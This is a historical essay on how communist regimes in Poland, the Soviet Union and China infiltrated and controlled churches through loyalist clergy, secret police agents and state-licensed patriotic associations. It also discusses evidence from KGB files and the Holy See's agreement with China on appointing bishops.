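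Piasecki's group later took the name PAX and built up a publishing house and profitable businesses. In 1953 the independent Catholic weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny* refused to print an obituary of Stalin, so the authorities closed it and gave the title to PAX. An official body thus took over the name and readers of an independent one, though it is unclear how many of those readers it persuaded. PAX published a paper under that name until 1956, when political changes allowed the old editors to return.

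Other governments concentrated on priests. In 1949 Czechoslovakia launched the Catholic Action movement, which soon failed after the bishops and the Vatican condemned it. A "peace movement" of Catholic clergy followed in 1951 under Josef Plojhar, a priest who was also minister of health. It broke up in 1968, and in 1971 the regime replaced it with an association named after Pope John XXIII's encyclical Pacem in Terris. Hungary's peace priests organized in August 1950, while the government was shutting down most religious orders. By the end of that month, the bishops had signed an agreement with the state. As in Russia, loyalist clergy were only one source of pressure on the bishops.

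### Poland's Patriot Priests

On 1 September 1949 the Polish regime created a section for priests in its official veterans' union. People called the section's members Patriot Priests, or sometimes red priests. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2019) write in *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration* that regional councils of priests, attached to the union's local branches, followed shortly after 1950. The regime aimed to recruit about 1,000 sympathizers, or roughly a tenth of the clergy.

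The Ministry of Public Security, which ran the secret police, organized the councils and sent people to parishes to find recruits. It looked for priests in open conflict with their bishops, and for survivors of concentration camps and Gestapo arrest, because it expected the survivors to be grateful to the Communists for their liberation. A veterans' union gave these men a respectable reason to join.

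The priests declared that they agreed completely with the bishops on matters of faith, but represented the Polish people in politics. By leaving the Mass alone, they avoided the Renovationists' mistake. Their periodicals, such as *The Citizen Priest* and *The Priest's Voice*, attacked the "tyrant" power of the Vatican and offered help with sermons. In 1953 one of these periodicals advised priests to follow quotations from the Bible with references to the six-year economic plan, collective farming and the fight against the Colorado beetle, a potato pest.

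Poland's bishops reacted carefully because they feared reprisals. The Vatican was bolder and excommunicated two of the leaders, Jan Czuj and Edmund Konarski, and then contributors to the movement's press. When writers began to publish anonymously, the pope excommunicated the whole editorial board. The priests started a new periodical, and more excommunications followed. By the third periodical the Vatican had stopped responding, since excommunication had no effect while the state protected the people being punished.

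The Communist regime also installed its own church administrators in the large territories Poland had gained from Germany in 1945. It did so because the expulsion of the Germans had left these territories without bishops and the Vatican refused to appoint Polish ones. This arrangement ended after the political thaw of 1956, when the Vatican filled the posts. With less protection from the state, many Patriot Priests submitted to their bishops, who moved some of them to smaller parishes. Others refused to move, even when Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, the head of the Polish Church, threatened to excommunicate them.

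In 1961 the state office for religious affairs still estimated that 8 per cent of the clergy sympathized with communism. That is close to the tenth that the regime had hoped to recruit, but sympathy is a looser category than membership, and the office had an incentive to find sympathizers.

### Did infiltration change what churchgoers thought?

Nalepa and Pop-Eleches used these priests to test how infiltration affects an organization. Their published article, *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), reports that the regime infiltrated the Church more successfully where the Church was more vulnerable after the war, and that infiltration weakened the Church's influence on the politics of frequent churchgoers. The figures below show the size of the effects only roughly, because they come from a January 2019 draft that Nalepa and Pop-Eleches marked as very preliminary.

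The draft estimates the share of Patriot Priests in each of Poland's 49 provinces using historians' work on Radio Free Europe reports from 1949 to 1956, because nobody has a complete list of infiltrated parishes. It compares these shares with an index of the Church's weakness in the late 1940s, which combines vacant bishoprics, the share of migrants in the population, and the number of years a province had spent in an independent Polish state between 1795 and 1939.

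Resettlement greatly changed parishes in Poland's new western and northern territories. About 3.5 million Germans had to leave, and mostly Polish settlers replaced them. Migrants made up over 90 per cent of the population in many of these areas, but less than 10 per cent in most of the east. In a new parish, the priest and congregation were strangers, so nobody could easily tell who might be an informer. There was also often a vacancy for a new priest.

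The predicted share of Patriot Priests was about two standard deviations higher in a province with a weak Church (the 90th percentile of the index) than in one with a robust Church (the 10th percentile). The empire that had ruled the province before 1918 mattered much less, as did the province's level of industry and schooling.

To measure the consequences, Nalepa and Pop-Eleches used seven surveys that the state polling centre CBOS ran between June 1985 and January 1989. The government had set up CBOS after the rise of Solidarity, when it realized that secret police reports gave too little warning of unrest. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches scored each person's politics as support for the Communist party minus support for the opposition, rescaled from 0 to 1, with 1 the most pro-communist.

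The important comparison is between churchgoers and other people in the same province. Settlers in the west might have been friendlier to the regime than people in Kraków for many reasons, but reasons that affected everyone in a province equally would not change the gap between these two groups. Regular churchgoers were generally more anti-communist, but this effect was weaker by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.08 points on the scale, in provinces with many Patriot Priests than in provinces with few. Loyalist bishops had a smaller effect, which fell just short of statistical significance.

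Infiltration had no detectable effect on church attendance and almost none on churchgoers' trust in the Church. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches infer that most parishioners did not know about the infiltrators, which would explain why the Polish Church kept its congregations when the Renovationists had lost theirs. But the Patriot Priests belonged to a public association with its own press, and the pope had excommunicated some of them by name. Parishioners may have known that their priest was a member and kept coming because he said Mass as before, or because there was no other church nearby.

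The effect was clearest among people born before 1950, who were old enough to have taken first communion by 1956. Among younger people, the effect of loyalist bishops disappeared, and that of Patriot Priests was small and uncertain. The campaign of the 1950s most likely had a lasting effect on those who lived through it.

Other explanations are possible. The data show who lived in an infiltrated province in the 1980s, but not who had listened to a Patriot Priest thirty years earlier, and many people had moved since. Infiltration was also heaviest where resettlement had been heaviest. The statistical model accounts for resettlement, but with only 49 provinces it cannot cleanly separate the two effects. Catholic settlers, for example, had a special reason to value a government that promised to keep Germany from reclaiming their homes. In 1948 Pope Pius XII had written to West German Catholics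 expressing sympathy for the Germans expelled from those territories, and Polish propaganda exploited the letter. If the letter damaged the Church's political authority most among settlers who went to Mass, the surveys would show the same pattern even if the Patriot Priests had no effect.

The surveys also cannot show what became of the infiltrators between 1961 and the 1980s. Some may have kept preaching, and the police had other collaborators. About a tenth of the clergy informed at some point under communist rule, according to an official Polish estimate in the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Church struggles to judge communist collaborators*. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches suggest in the draft that winding down the campaign in the 1950s contributed to the fall of communism three decades later. That is a guess, since it depends on what would have happened in Poland if the campaign had continued. The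 best evidence for it is that many of the priests submitted to their bishops once the state protected them less, though others still held out.

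## How the Soviet state managed the Moscow Patriarchate from 1943

Poland's Patriot Priests were a minority in a Church whose bishops mostly resisted the state, whereas in the Soviet Union the state came to decide who the Orthodox bishops were. This arrangement grew out of a declaration of 29 July 1927 by Metropolitan Sergius, who was standing in for the Church's imprisoned head. Sergius had recently spent three and a half months in prison, according to Dunlop's *The Russian Orthodox Church in the Millennium Year*. He identified the Church with the state's successes, going further than Patriarch Tikhon had in 1923. In return, the authorities gave Sergius's new synod the legal registration they had denied Tikhon's administration for years.

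Shumylo (2025), in *The ROC and the KGB*, calls this a police coup and says the police had recruited Sergius. He is openly hostile to the Patriarchate, and his only cited sources for the recruitment are an earlier critic's history and a book of his own. The consequences are better documented. Many bishops refused to recognize the synod. Sergius removed them from their dioceses, and the police treated their refusal as proof that they belonged to an anti-Soviet underground. The police arrested more than 19,000 clergy in a sweep against these opponents between July 1931 and April 1932.

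Loyalty did not protect Sergius's own side for long. Patock calculates in *The Bishops of the Moscow Patriarchate Today* that no more than four bishops still held office by the end of 1939. All the others were dead, imprisoned, exiled or abroad.

### The settlement of 1943

The war changed Stalin's policy. On the night of 4 September 1943 he received Sergius and two other metropolitans in the Kremlin and told them to call a council of bishops. Four days later 19 bishops elected Sergius patriarch. Over the next three years the Church ordained 40 bishops, and another 42 came back from prison, camp or exile, which the Church called retirement.

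Stalin gained a patriotic ally in the Church and could present himself to his Western allies as tolerant of religion. Within weeks the Archbishop of York visited Moscow and told reporters that the Soviet Union had complete freedom of religion. Shumylo thinks Stalin mainly wanted to impress the Allies before the Tehran Conference that November, while Patock stresses the Church's help in rallying the population. Stalin also needed an organization that could absorb the thousands of churches that had reopened under German occupation, in regions the Red Army was retaking.

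The Patriarchate absorbed the Renovationists and the Greek Catholics. It also took over the separate Orthodox churches of Ukraine, Belarus, Estonia and Latvia, and the police arrested clergy who refused to join. It then had a monopoly on lawful Orthodox worship, much like the official unions' monopoly over labour.

### Who gave the orders

The Politburo and the Central Committee's propaganda department set policy. The Council for the Affairs of the Russian Orthodox Church, a government agency founded in 1943, dealt with the patriarch. Its first chairman, Georgy Karpov, came from the secret police, where he headed the church department. In December 1965 the government merged the council with the agency for other faiths to form the Council for Religious Affairs, according to Meerson's *The Russian Orthodox Church 1965-1980*. The original council and its successor both had regional commissioners,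 who dealt with bishops and priests. The secret police became the KGB in 1954 and later had its own religion section, the Fourth Department of the Fifth Directorate.

*Chekists in Cassocks* (Armes) describes a single chain of command from the Politburo through the propaganda department and the Council to the KGB. This probably oversimplifies, since the KGB answered to the Party leadership and competed with the Council for influence. *Agency-Operational Activities of Soviet Special Services* (Olitskyi, 2025), a study of Ukraine's KGB files, concludes that the Council's growing role in the late 1950s pushed the KGB to find better agents. Often several offices each had a veto. A 1987 document shows that the Church needed approval from the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the Council's chairman and the propaganda department to send priests to Brazil and Uruguay.

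In the mid-1950s, probably no more than 50 KGB officers in all of Ukraine worked on the Orthodox Church, which had more than 5,000 priests there. The job carried little prestige, and few officers stayed in it for more than a few years. So few officers could manage because they concentrated on the Church's leaders. The colonel in charge in Kyiv personally handled the head of the Church in Ukraine, Metropolitan Ioann.

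### The levers

Priests could serve only if the local commissioner registered them, so an official could end a priest's career without a trial. Bourdeaux's *The Black Quinquennium* describes officials who used this threat to make priests turn children away from communion. Parishes needed registration too. In 1987 Dunlop asked a Leningrad city official why nearly five million people had only 15 Orthodox churches. The official replied that the Church decided how many it needed, but no church could open without the approval of both the city and the Council.

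The state used this power most heavily under Nikita Khrushchev, between 1959 and 1964. Shumylo puts the number of churches at 14,477 in 1949 and 7,523 in 1966. Bourdeaux, writing abroad in 1981, started from a much higher figure, 20,000 to 22,000, and thought that at least half had closed. The number of monasteries fell from 69 to at most ten, and the number of seminaries from eight to three.

The Council also vetted every new bishop and every transfer. A bishop who preached well, ordained many priests or was active in ministry to young people could expect a warning from the commissioner and then a move to another diocese.

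In July 1961 the patriarch invited the bishops to a monastery near Moscow for the feast of St Sergius. According to an anonymous account that circulated illegally a few years later, most of them learned only on arrival, from one another, that they were to hold a council the next day. They approved a prepared text that transferred the management of parishes from priests to parish councils of twenty lay members. An executive made up of the warden, secretary and treasurer made most of the decisions, and the local government had to approve all three officers. Officials could therefore install people who disrupted parish life, and could more easily present church closures as lawful. On paper the rule gave power to the laity, which some reformers had wanted in 1905.

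A Chronicle of Current Events, an underground human rights bulletin, reported a lecture on seminary admissions that Vasily Furov, a deputy chairman of the Council, gave to encyclopaedia staff in May 1976. The seminaries had two applicants for each place but turned many away, some for being "religious fanatics", although the country had only 5,900 priests for 7,500 Orthodox churches. The KGB also wanted its own people among the students, and a secret directive of 1961 ordered officers to exploit the roughly 600 then in training.

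Foreign travel was a reward that the state could withhold. From about 1962, a three-year postgraduate course in Moscow trained young clergy for work abroad, apparently with some political instruction. About 17 of the bishops in office in 1987 had taken it. The course did not always produce the clergy the Council wanted. Furov complained that some young bishops with this training had come home and begun to build up choirs, ordain priests and criticize the decisions of 1961.

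### Protest inside and outside the Church

In the summer of 1965 Archbishop Yermogen of Kaluga led eight bishops in privately asking the patriarch to reconsider the 1961 rule. The appeal failed and led to Yermogen's removal to a remote monastery. That November two Moscow priests, Nikolai Eshliman and Gleb Yakunin, wrote open letters accusing the Church's leaders of breaking canon law and the Council of breaking the Soviet law that separated church and state. The patriarch suspended both priests.

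Meerson, an Orthodox priest, writes that nearly all the clergy sympathized, yet no mass resistance followed. He thinks they were too frightened and had no press or organization except the Patriarchate's. An official body can prevent mass resistance without persuading anyone, because people who privately agree with each other cannot act together.

Yakunin helped to found the Christian Committee for the Defence of Believers' Rights in 1976. By 1979 the committee had sent hundreds of documents to the West. The KGB arrested Yakunin that November, and a court sentenced him to five years in a camp and five in exile. In May 1987 Metropolitan Yuvenali, the second most senior bishop, spent three hours with Alexander Ogorodnikov, a layman just out of prison. Dunlop presumes that Yuvenali hoped to steer him towards something less troublesome, which would be a case of channelling. But Yuvenali had little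 to offer. He declined to seek changes to the law, intercede for prisoners or bless a petition to reopen Kyiv's Monastery of the Caves, which he said would reopen when the Lord wished.

Other believers stayed outside the licensed Church. Shumylo estimates that in the early 1960s the underground Orthodox, heirs of the bishops who had rejected Sergius, still had at least 100 secret priests and more than 1,000 communities. Furov counted 1,200 illegal congregations of various sects in 1976, including those of Baptists who had broken with their official union. State control thus drove some of the most committed believers outside the Patriarchate's authority, though the KGB still pursued them.

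### What the files prove

Furov's report to the Party's Central Committee, covering 1974 and 1975, was the first inside account of the system to reach the West. Émigrés published a leaked copy in 1979. Furov divided the bishops into three groups. The most loyal understood that the state did not want religion to grow, and did nothing special to promote it. A middle group obeyed the law but encouraged their priests and attracted young people. The rest tried to evade the law or to deceive or bribe officials. At most 17 of the 57 bishops he named were in the most loyal group, but in 1987 five of the seven permanent members of the Holy Synod, the Church's governing body, came from that group.

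Readers in 1979 could reasonably doubt that the leaked copy of Furov's report was authentic, because they had no original to compare it with. However, Yakunin had independently described the same controls, and Furov's 1976 lecture has the same satisfied tone. Even if the report is authentic, it may not be accurate. Patock compares it to the success stories that Soviet officials habitually wrote for their superiors. In the lecture, Furov admitted that the Council published a figure of 20,000 religious congregations when it knew of only 16,000, so that critics would not accuse it of stamping out religion.

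After the failed coup of August 1991, a parliamentary commission under Lev Ponomarev gained access to the KGB's files on religion. Yakunin, by then a member of parliament, was one of the investigators. Wallace Daniel's biography of him, *Freedom and the Captive Mind*, describes the files as disordered and incomplete, without the registers that matched code names to real ones. The journalist Alexander Nezhny instead identified agents by comparing their foreign trips with those reported in the Patriarchate's journal. He identified "Adamant" as Metropolitan Yuvenali, "Abbat" as Metropolitan Pitirim, head of church publishing, and "Antonov" as Metropolitan Filaret of Kiev.

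The investigators concluded that "Drozdov" was Patriarch Aleksi II. An Estonian KGB report for 1958, which surfaced in Tallinn later in the 1990s, supports this conclusion. Officers wrote in it that they had recruited "Drozdov" that year, and described him as an Orthodox priest born in 1929 whom they expected to become a bishop in Estonia. Aleksi was an Estonian priest born in 1929, and he became bishop of Tallinn in 1961. The Patriarchate denied that he had been an agent.

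The commission had access for only about four months. The speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, ended it early in 1992, after Aleksi and the head of foreign intelligence came to see him.

Yakunin said that nine out of ten of the top hierarchy had been agents, and another priest, Georgi Edelshtein, said that half of all clergy had been. Ukraine's files support the claim about bishops much better than the one about priests. RISU's *In 1947, 15 Orthodox bishops of 18 were the KGB agents* reports on a secret police document found by the historian Roman Skakun. For 1960, Olitskyi gives a figure of 290 agents among the clergy, equal to about 5 per cent of Ukraine's 5,426 Orthodox priests. Edelshtein was speaking of a later period and may have included people who merely talked to officials, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

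An agent file is good evidence that an officer registered someone as a source and credited him with certain actions, but weaker evidence of why the person agreed, what he said or whom he hurt. Officers had reason to exaggerate, and in its own reviews in Ukraine the KGB complained of recruits who existed mainly to fill out the figures. Some churchmen suggested that an officer had padded his reports with Aleksi's name. That explanation is less convincing for a March 1983 report on a protest by monks at the Pskov Caves Monastery. According to the report, "Drozdov" and another agent carried out "educational work", after which four monks went to other parishes and four more had to leave the diocese, transfers that a superior could easily have checked.

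The same caution applies to Patriarch Kirill, who succeeded Aleksi in 2009. In 2023 Swiss media reported that he had been agent "Mikhailov", citing files in the Swiss Federal Archives. *Policing Religion in the Soviet Union* (2024) points out that these files mention him 37 times but give no details of any work as an agent. The lack of a file does not prove that someone was not an agent either, because the Council destroyed some of its papers before it closed in 1991.

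Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied files and brought his notes to Britain in 1992, also recorded operations against the underground churches. According to the summary in the Wilson Center's *By the Church Gates* (2007), the KGB had penetrated the top leadership of the underground True Orthodox Church in the 1960s, although Yakunin had believed that the most deeply hidden churches escaped infiltration. Historians cannot check most of Mitrokhin's notes while the original files stay closed in Moscow.

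### The World Council of Churches

The bishops' meeting of July 1961 also approved the Patriarchate's entry into the World Council of Churches (WCC), a Geneva-based body of mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches. That November, a delegation led by the future Metropolitan Nikodim attended the WCC's assembly in New Delhi. Soviet officials were closing thousands of churches at the time, but the delegates behaved as if conditions at home were normal, and nobody at the assembly challenged them.

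The files opened in 1991 include several KGB reports on the World Council of Churches (WCC). In 1980 four agents had a "favorable influence" on its general secretary, Philip Potter, when he visited Moscow. In 1983 the KGB sent 47 agents to the WCC assembly in Vancouver, and in 1984 it reported that its agents had helped elect Potter's successor, Emilio Castro. After a meeting in Moscow in 1989, the KGB took credit for eight public statements and three official letters that followed the socialist countries' line.

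The reports show a large and persistent KGB effort to influence the WCC, which Armes takes as abundant evidence that the KGB ensured its support for Soviet positions. But the officers were reporting on their own success, and the reports don't show that Castro would have lost without them. Soviet delegates also could not keep every awkward subject off the agenda. In 1975 Yakunin and the layman Lev Regelson appealed to the WCC's assembly in Nairobi to defend persecuted believers. A newspaper at the assembly printed their letter, and the delegates debated it but settled on a mild resolution.

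### Did compromise save the Church?

Defenders of the bishops argue that somebody had to keep the churches open, since most believers could not practise their faith underground. Patock quotes a Russian saying that even a bad bishop can ordain a hundred good priests. Meerson sees the Church's diplomacy as self-defence, because a state that needed bishops to impress foreigners could not easily abolish them. He notes that Nikodim, who served Soviet foreign policy most convincingly, was also the Church's most independent administrator. Between 1965 and 1980 the numbers of seminarians and parish clergy rose.

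Zoia Krakhmalnikova, a writer who spent a year in prison and then went into exile for publishing a Christian journal, rejected the idea that the bishops were captives. She wrote that she had never seen handcuffs on Patriarch Pimen, only bishops riding in comfort in official limousines. Shumylo adds that the declaration of 1927 saved nobody, since by 1940 Sergius had just over 100 working churches left in the Russian republic.

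The record supports the defence only for some periods. The loyalty of Sergius and his successors prevented neither the destruction of the 1930s nor Khrushchev's closures. Loyalty probably did help in 1943, when Stalin wanted a church he could trust. Protest also worked sometimes. Bourdeaux credits the survival of the Pochaev monastery in Ukraine mainly to a campaign in the West that its monks and neighbours had prompted. But such a campaign could save one famous monastery more easily than thousands of village churches. In the 1930s, the police had also shot or imprisoned most of the bishops who openly refused.

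### Collaborators after 1991

Neither the Russian state nor the Church removed clergy for having worked with the KGB. In 1992 Yakunin told Christianity Today that the Baptists were trying to get rid of infiltrators but the Orthodox Church had made "not one single move" to do so. The following year the Holy Synod defrocked him for standing for parliament against its orders. In a June 1991 newspaper interview, Aleksi had asked forgiveness from people hurt by the bishops' silence and concessions, but he never admitted to being an agent. Archbishop Khrizostom of Vilnius did admit it, saying in 1992 that he had cooperated with the KGB for 18 years, though he denied informing on anyone.

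Most new evidence has come from outside Russia. Latvia put its KGB card index online in 2018, but the cards contain little about what the people named on them did. Ukraine has released far more since a package of laws opened its KGB archive to the public in 2015. In a 2025 book, Skakun used that archive to reconstruct who the agents among Ukraine's Orthodox bishops were from 1939 to 1964 and what tasks they received.

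In the Ukrainian files, KGB officers also complained around 1960 that many of their agents passed on only superficial information and that some concealed anti-Soviet talk among the clergy. Olitskyi found that some agents helped revive theology courses, raise money for church repairs and organize pilgrimages. The KGB responded by looking for fewer but better-placed agents, especially among bishops and their staff.

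## China's patriotic religious associations since 1950

The Chinese Communists faced a much smaller Christian population than their Soviet or Polish counterparts. In 1949 China had about three million Catholics and at most a million Protestants, among more than 500 million people. The new government worried mainly about Christians' foreign ties, since missionaries and foreign donors still supported much of church life and the Vatican opposed communism. But many Chinese Christians resented foreign control, so the government could build its official bodies around a cause they already supported.

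### Building the two associations

The Protestant slogan of self-government, self-support and self-propagation came from missionaries. Henry Venn in London and Rufus Anderson in Boston had argued in the nineteenth century that mission churches should aim for all three. In May 1950 a group of Protestants led by Wu Yaozong, an official of the Young Men's Christian Association, met Premier Zhou Enlai. They then issued a manifesto urging churches to rid themselves of imperialist influence and support the new state. By 1954 more than 400,000 Protestants had signed it.

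The Korean War made it harder for Christians to stay out of Wu's movement. In December 1950 the United States froze Chinese assets, and Beijing ordered religious bodies that depended on American money to cut their ties with their American funders. The following spring the movement began holding meetings at which Christians denounced missionaries and fellow pastors as agents of imperialism. In 1954 it became the Three-Self Patriotic Movement, which expected pastors to attend political study, join campaigns and accept its leadership.

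The best-known pastor who refused to join the Three-Self Patriotic Movement was Wang Mingdao. His Beijing church had never taken foreign money and was already self-governing, self-supporting and self-propagating, as the movement required, so his case shows that the government wanted loyalty as well as independence from foreigners. Wang refused on theological grounds, because he regarded the movement's leader, Wu Yaozong, and his allies as modernists who did not believe the Bible. Police arrested him in 1955. He was released after signing a confession, but he later withdrew it and was imprisoned again until 1980. In 1958 the movement merged the Protestant denominations and closed most of their churches, leaving four of the 65 in Beijing.

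Catholics took longer to organize. In 1955 police in Shanghai arrested Bishop Ignatius Kung Pin-mei and hundreds of priests and lay people. The Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association was founded in the summer of 1957. Its founding resolution accepted the pope's authority over doctrine but rejected political and economic ties with the Vatican, much as Poland's Patriot Priests had separated faith from politics. That position lasted until April 1958, when the official church, with many dioceses lacking bishops, began to elect and consecrate its own. Pope Pius XII declared that anyone who took part in such a consecration was automatically excommunicated.

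Protestants and Catholics who refused to join the official bodies organized differently. Protestants who rejected the Three-Self Movement could meet in homes, in what became known as house churches, because a congregation needs only a room and someone to preach. Catholics need priests ordained by a bishop whom other bishops have consecrated, so an underground Catholic church had to maintain a secret hierarchy.

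### The Cultural Revolution and Document 19

In 1966 Red Guards attacked churches, temples and mosques, whether or not their clergy were loyal. The patriotic associations stopped functioning, and many of their leaders went to labour camps alongside the people they had denounced. For more than a decade China had no official church, and Christians worshipped in secret.

In March 1982 the Party's Central Committee issued Document 19, the basic statement of religious policy since Mao. The Committee reported that the number of Protestants had risen from 700,000 in 1949 to about three million, and the number of Catholics from 2.7 million to more than three million. These increases surprised the Party. The Committee still expected religion to die out eventually, but concluded that force had driven believers underground, where they were harder to manage. It ordered officials to reopen places of worship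 and revive the patriotic associations. The associations were to help carry out Party policy, educate believers in patriotism and represent their lawful interests, a combination of duties similar to the one Lenin had given trade unions.

Document 19 banned Protestant meetings in homes in principle, but officials were not to enforce the ban too rigidly, and the patriotic associations were to persuade worshippers to make other arrangements. Local officials could therefore tolerate a house church for years and then close it without any change in the law.

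Two new bodies, the China Christian Council and a Catholic bishops' conference, joined the older associations in 1980. Underground Catholics also rebuilt. In 1981 Bishop Fan Xueyan of Baoding, who had spent most of the previous two decades in prison, secretly consecrated three bishops without asking Rome, and Pope John Paul II approved the consecrations afterwards.

### What the Party learned from Eastern Europe

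Churches sheltered opposition in Poland and East Germany before the communist governments there fell in 1989. In April 1990 Chen Yun, one of the Chinese Communist Party's most senior elders, wrote to its general secretary, Jiang Zemin, that enemies at home and abroad had always used religion to win over the masses, especially the young. He called this a bitter lesson from the countries where communists had just lost power.

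The comparison was strained, since Christians were a small minority in China and nearly everyone in Poland was Catholic. Eastern Europe was also only one reason for the tighter rules. The Party had circulated a plan for stricter control of Catholics in February 1989, before any Eastern European government fell. That May, Bishop Ding Guangxun, who headed both official Protestant bodies, publicly supported the student protesters in Beijing. The official churches, like the official unions, had proved less reliable than the Party wanted.

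In Document 6, issued in February 1991, the Party and government told officials to resist foreign infiltration, strengthen the patriotic associations and register every place of worship. Regulations issued in 1994 made registration a legal requirement. Broader regulations followed in 2005, and a stricter version took effect in 2018.

### How the system works now

The state recognizes five religions: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. Each has a national association, and Catholicism and Protestantism each have a second body. Since 2018 the Party's United Front Work Department, which manages relations with groups outside the Party, has run religious affairs directly rather than through a government agency.

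The state controls congregations by registering both their meeting places and their clergy. A congregation needs a permit for its meeting place, and its clergy need certificates from the official association for their religion, which reports them to the authorities. The two requirements reinforce each other. When Shouwang, a large house church of Beijing professionals, applied to register in 2005, officials refused because the Three-Self Movement had not certified its clergy. In practice, an independent Protestant church must give up its independence to obtain legal status.

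Rules that took effect in May 2021 require clergy to support the Party's leadership and to be listed in a national database. A code of September 2025 bars them from preaching by livestream or in chat groups, except on platforms run by licensed religious bodies. According to *China obliga a sacerdotes y obispos a profesar lealtad al Partido Comunista* (2026), an article from the conservative Catholic outlet InfoVaticana, a new rule obliges official Catholic clergy and nuns to profess their adherence to the Party in public. It is unclear how much this adds, because the 2021 rules already required clergy to support the Party.

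Local governments also encourage the public to report "illegal" religious activity. Human Rights Watch counted more than 12 cities that introduced such measures in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *China introduces measures to encourage people to report 'illegal' religious activities* (2026). Chengdu pays up to $120 for verified information. One prefecture in Yunnan listed 35 kinds of reportable activity, including worship in private homes. AsiaNews' *China planning algorithm to control religions vs Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) reports that the religious affairs administration has publicized a university computing centre that is to use generative AI to find religious ideas at odds with the Party's line.

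### How many Christians, and in which churches

Estimates of the number of Christians in China differ by a factor of five. The main estimates come from a government white paper, two large household surveys run by Chinese universities (the General Social Survey and the Family Panel Studies), the Pew Research Center in Washington, and Asia Harvest, a missionary organization.

| Source | Estimate | Method |
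|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2018 | 38 million Protestants, 6 million Catholics | Official figures, with no published method |
| General Social Survey, 2018 | About 20 million adults | Interviewers asked people to name their religion |
| Family Panel Studies, 2018 | About 81 million adults | Interviewers asked which deities people believed in, and allowed several answers |
| Pew, for 2010 | 58 million Protestants, 9 million Catholics | Official figures combined with church reports and expert estimates |
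| Asia Harvest, about 2010 | More than 100 million | Local reports, mostly from churches, added up by area |

The two surveys took place in the same year, so the gap between them comes mostly from the difference in their questions. Naming Christianity as one's religion suggests membership, which someone who worships illegally has reason to hide from a stranger. The question about deities is less threatening, but many of those who said they believed in Jesus also believed in Buddha or other gods. Church reports tend to overcount, because networks may include everyone who ever attended and two networks may count the same person.

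Neither survey separates registered from unregistered believers. Pew did, and estimated that 35 million of 58 million Protestants and about 3.3 million of 9 million Catholics were outside the official churches. Those shares are much less certain than the totals because they rest on the judgement of churches and specialists, and because many people attend both kinds of church. Pew's later review of the surveys, *Measuring Religion in China* (2023), found no clear growth after 2010 in the share of adults who called themselves Christian. Growth may have stopped, or more people may be hiding their faith.

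### Rivals or neighbours?

Both the official Protestant church and house churches grew enormously after the official church reopened in 1979, so the official church did not crowd out its rivals. One reason house churches grew is a shortage of legal places to worship. The white paper lists about 60,000 Protestant churches and meeting points, or one for every 630 Protestants it counts, and that count probably leaves out many people in house churches. The sociologist Fenggang Yang argued in *The Red, Black, and Gray Markets of Religion in China* (2006) that when a state restricts the legal ("red") supply of religion without reducing demand, people turn to a "gray" market of groups that are neither clearly legal nor clearly banned.

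Official churches also help unregistered churches by printing and selling Bibles legally and by training people who later leave to join them. *Pathways to the Pulpit* (2009), Carsten Vala's study of how both kinds of church prepare their leaders, found that some graduates of official seminaries went on to serve unregistered congregations. Similarly, Ezra Jin was a pastor in an official Beijing church before he studied in the United States and founded the independent Zion Church in 2007.

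Marie-Eve Reny interviewed house church leaders in several cities for *Authoritarian Containment* (2018) and found that local police often left a church alone if it stayed small, avoided politics and kept officers informed. The police thus got the information that an official body would have supplied, without forcing anyone to join one. Churches under this arrangement survive but can't easily grow or link up with others, so the number of house churches alone is a poor measure of their freedom.

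Catholic loyalties overlapped even more. Richard Madsen's *China's Catholics* (1998), based partly on fieldwork around Tianjin, describes communities in which official and underground Catholics were sometimes bitter enemies and sometimes relatives living in the same village. Many bishops of the official church quietly asked the pope to recognize them, and he usually did. In January 2000 the official church planned to consecrate about a dozen bishops without papal approval, but it consecrated only five after other candidates withdrew. Most students at the national seminary stayed away from the ceremony. The Soviet pattern was almost the reverse, with bishops secretly loyal to the police.

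Official status does not guarantee safety for churches or their leaders. Between 2014 and 2016, the authorities in Zhejiang province removed crosses from more than a thousand churches, many of them registered. Gu Yuese, who led the province's official Christian council, objected to the removals. He lost his post, and police detained him in 2016.

### The Vatican agreement

By 2018 most official bishops had Rome's approval, but seven living ones did not, and about 30 underground bishops lacked Beijing's recognition. On 22 September 2018 the Holy See and China signed a provisional agreement on appointing bishops, and Pope Francis lifted the seven men's excommunications. The two sides have never published the agreement, but have renewed it for two years in 2020, two more in 2022 and four more in 2024.

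In the appointment of Ding Zuyao as bishop of Haimen, in Jiangsu province, official Catholic bodies acted before the pope. They chose him as the candidate on 14 May 2026. According to Agenzia Fides' *Consacrazione del Vescovo di Haimen* (2026), Pope Leo XIV appointed him on 24 August, and he was consecrated on 15 October. Kathpress' *Chinesischer Bischof sechs Wochen nach Papst-Ernennung geweiht* reports that a candidate needs the Party's consent before his name goes to the pope. At the ceremony, a priest read out the approval of the official bishops' conference. InfoVaticana's *Nuevo obispo en China* (2026) notes that the Chinese announcement mentioned neither the pope nor the agreement, so each side could present the appointment as its own.

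Supporters of the agreement argue that Catholics should not have to choose between a bishop the state accepts and one the pope accepts. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and the policy's main defender, acknowledged in November 2026 that all agreements are imperfect and said the task is to improve this one (Limbu, 2026, *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo’s approval of China bishop appointments despite ‘imperfect’*). The agreement has also filled long vacancies. Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, got a bishop in July 2026 after nearly 20 years without one (Shi, 2026, *Vatican, Beijing agree on new China bishop as ordination fills 20-year vacancy*). Fides counts the Haimen consecration as the nineteenth under the agreement, and official bodies no longer openly consecrate bishops without the pope's approval.

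Cardinal Joseph Zen, the retired bishop of Hong Kong, calls the policy a betrayal of the Catholics who suffered for refusing to join the official church. He objects that the Party chooses the candidates, so a pope can only reject names until he tires. He also thinks the Vatican is repeating its diplomacy with communist Eastern Europe, which in his view gained little and demoralized the faithful. His main example is the diocese of Mindong in Fujian, where Rome asked the underground bishop, Guo Xijin, to step down and serve under one of the seven men it had just pardoned. Guo agreed, then withdrew from public duties in 2020. Zen advised underground priests who lost their churches to go home, pray with their families and wait, and he did not call for open revolt.

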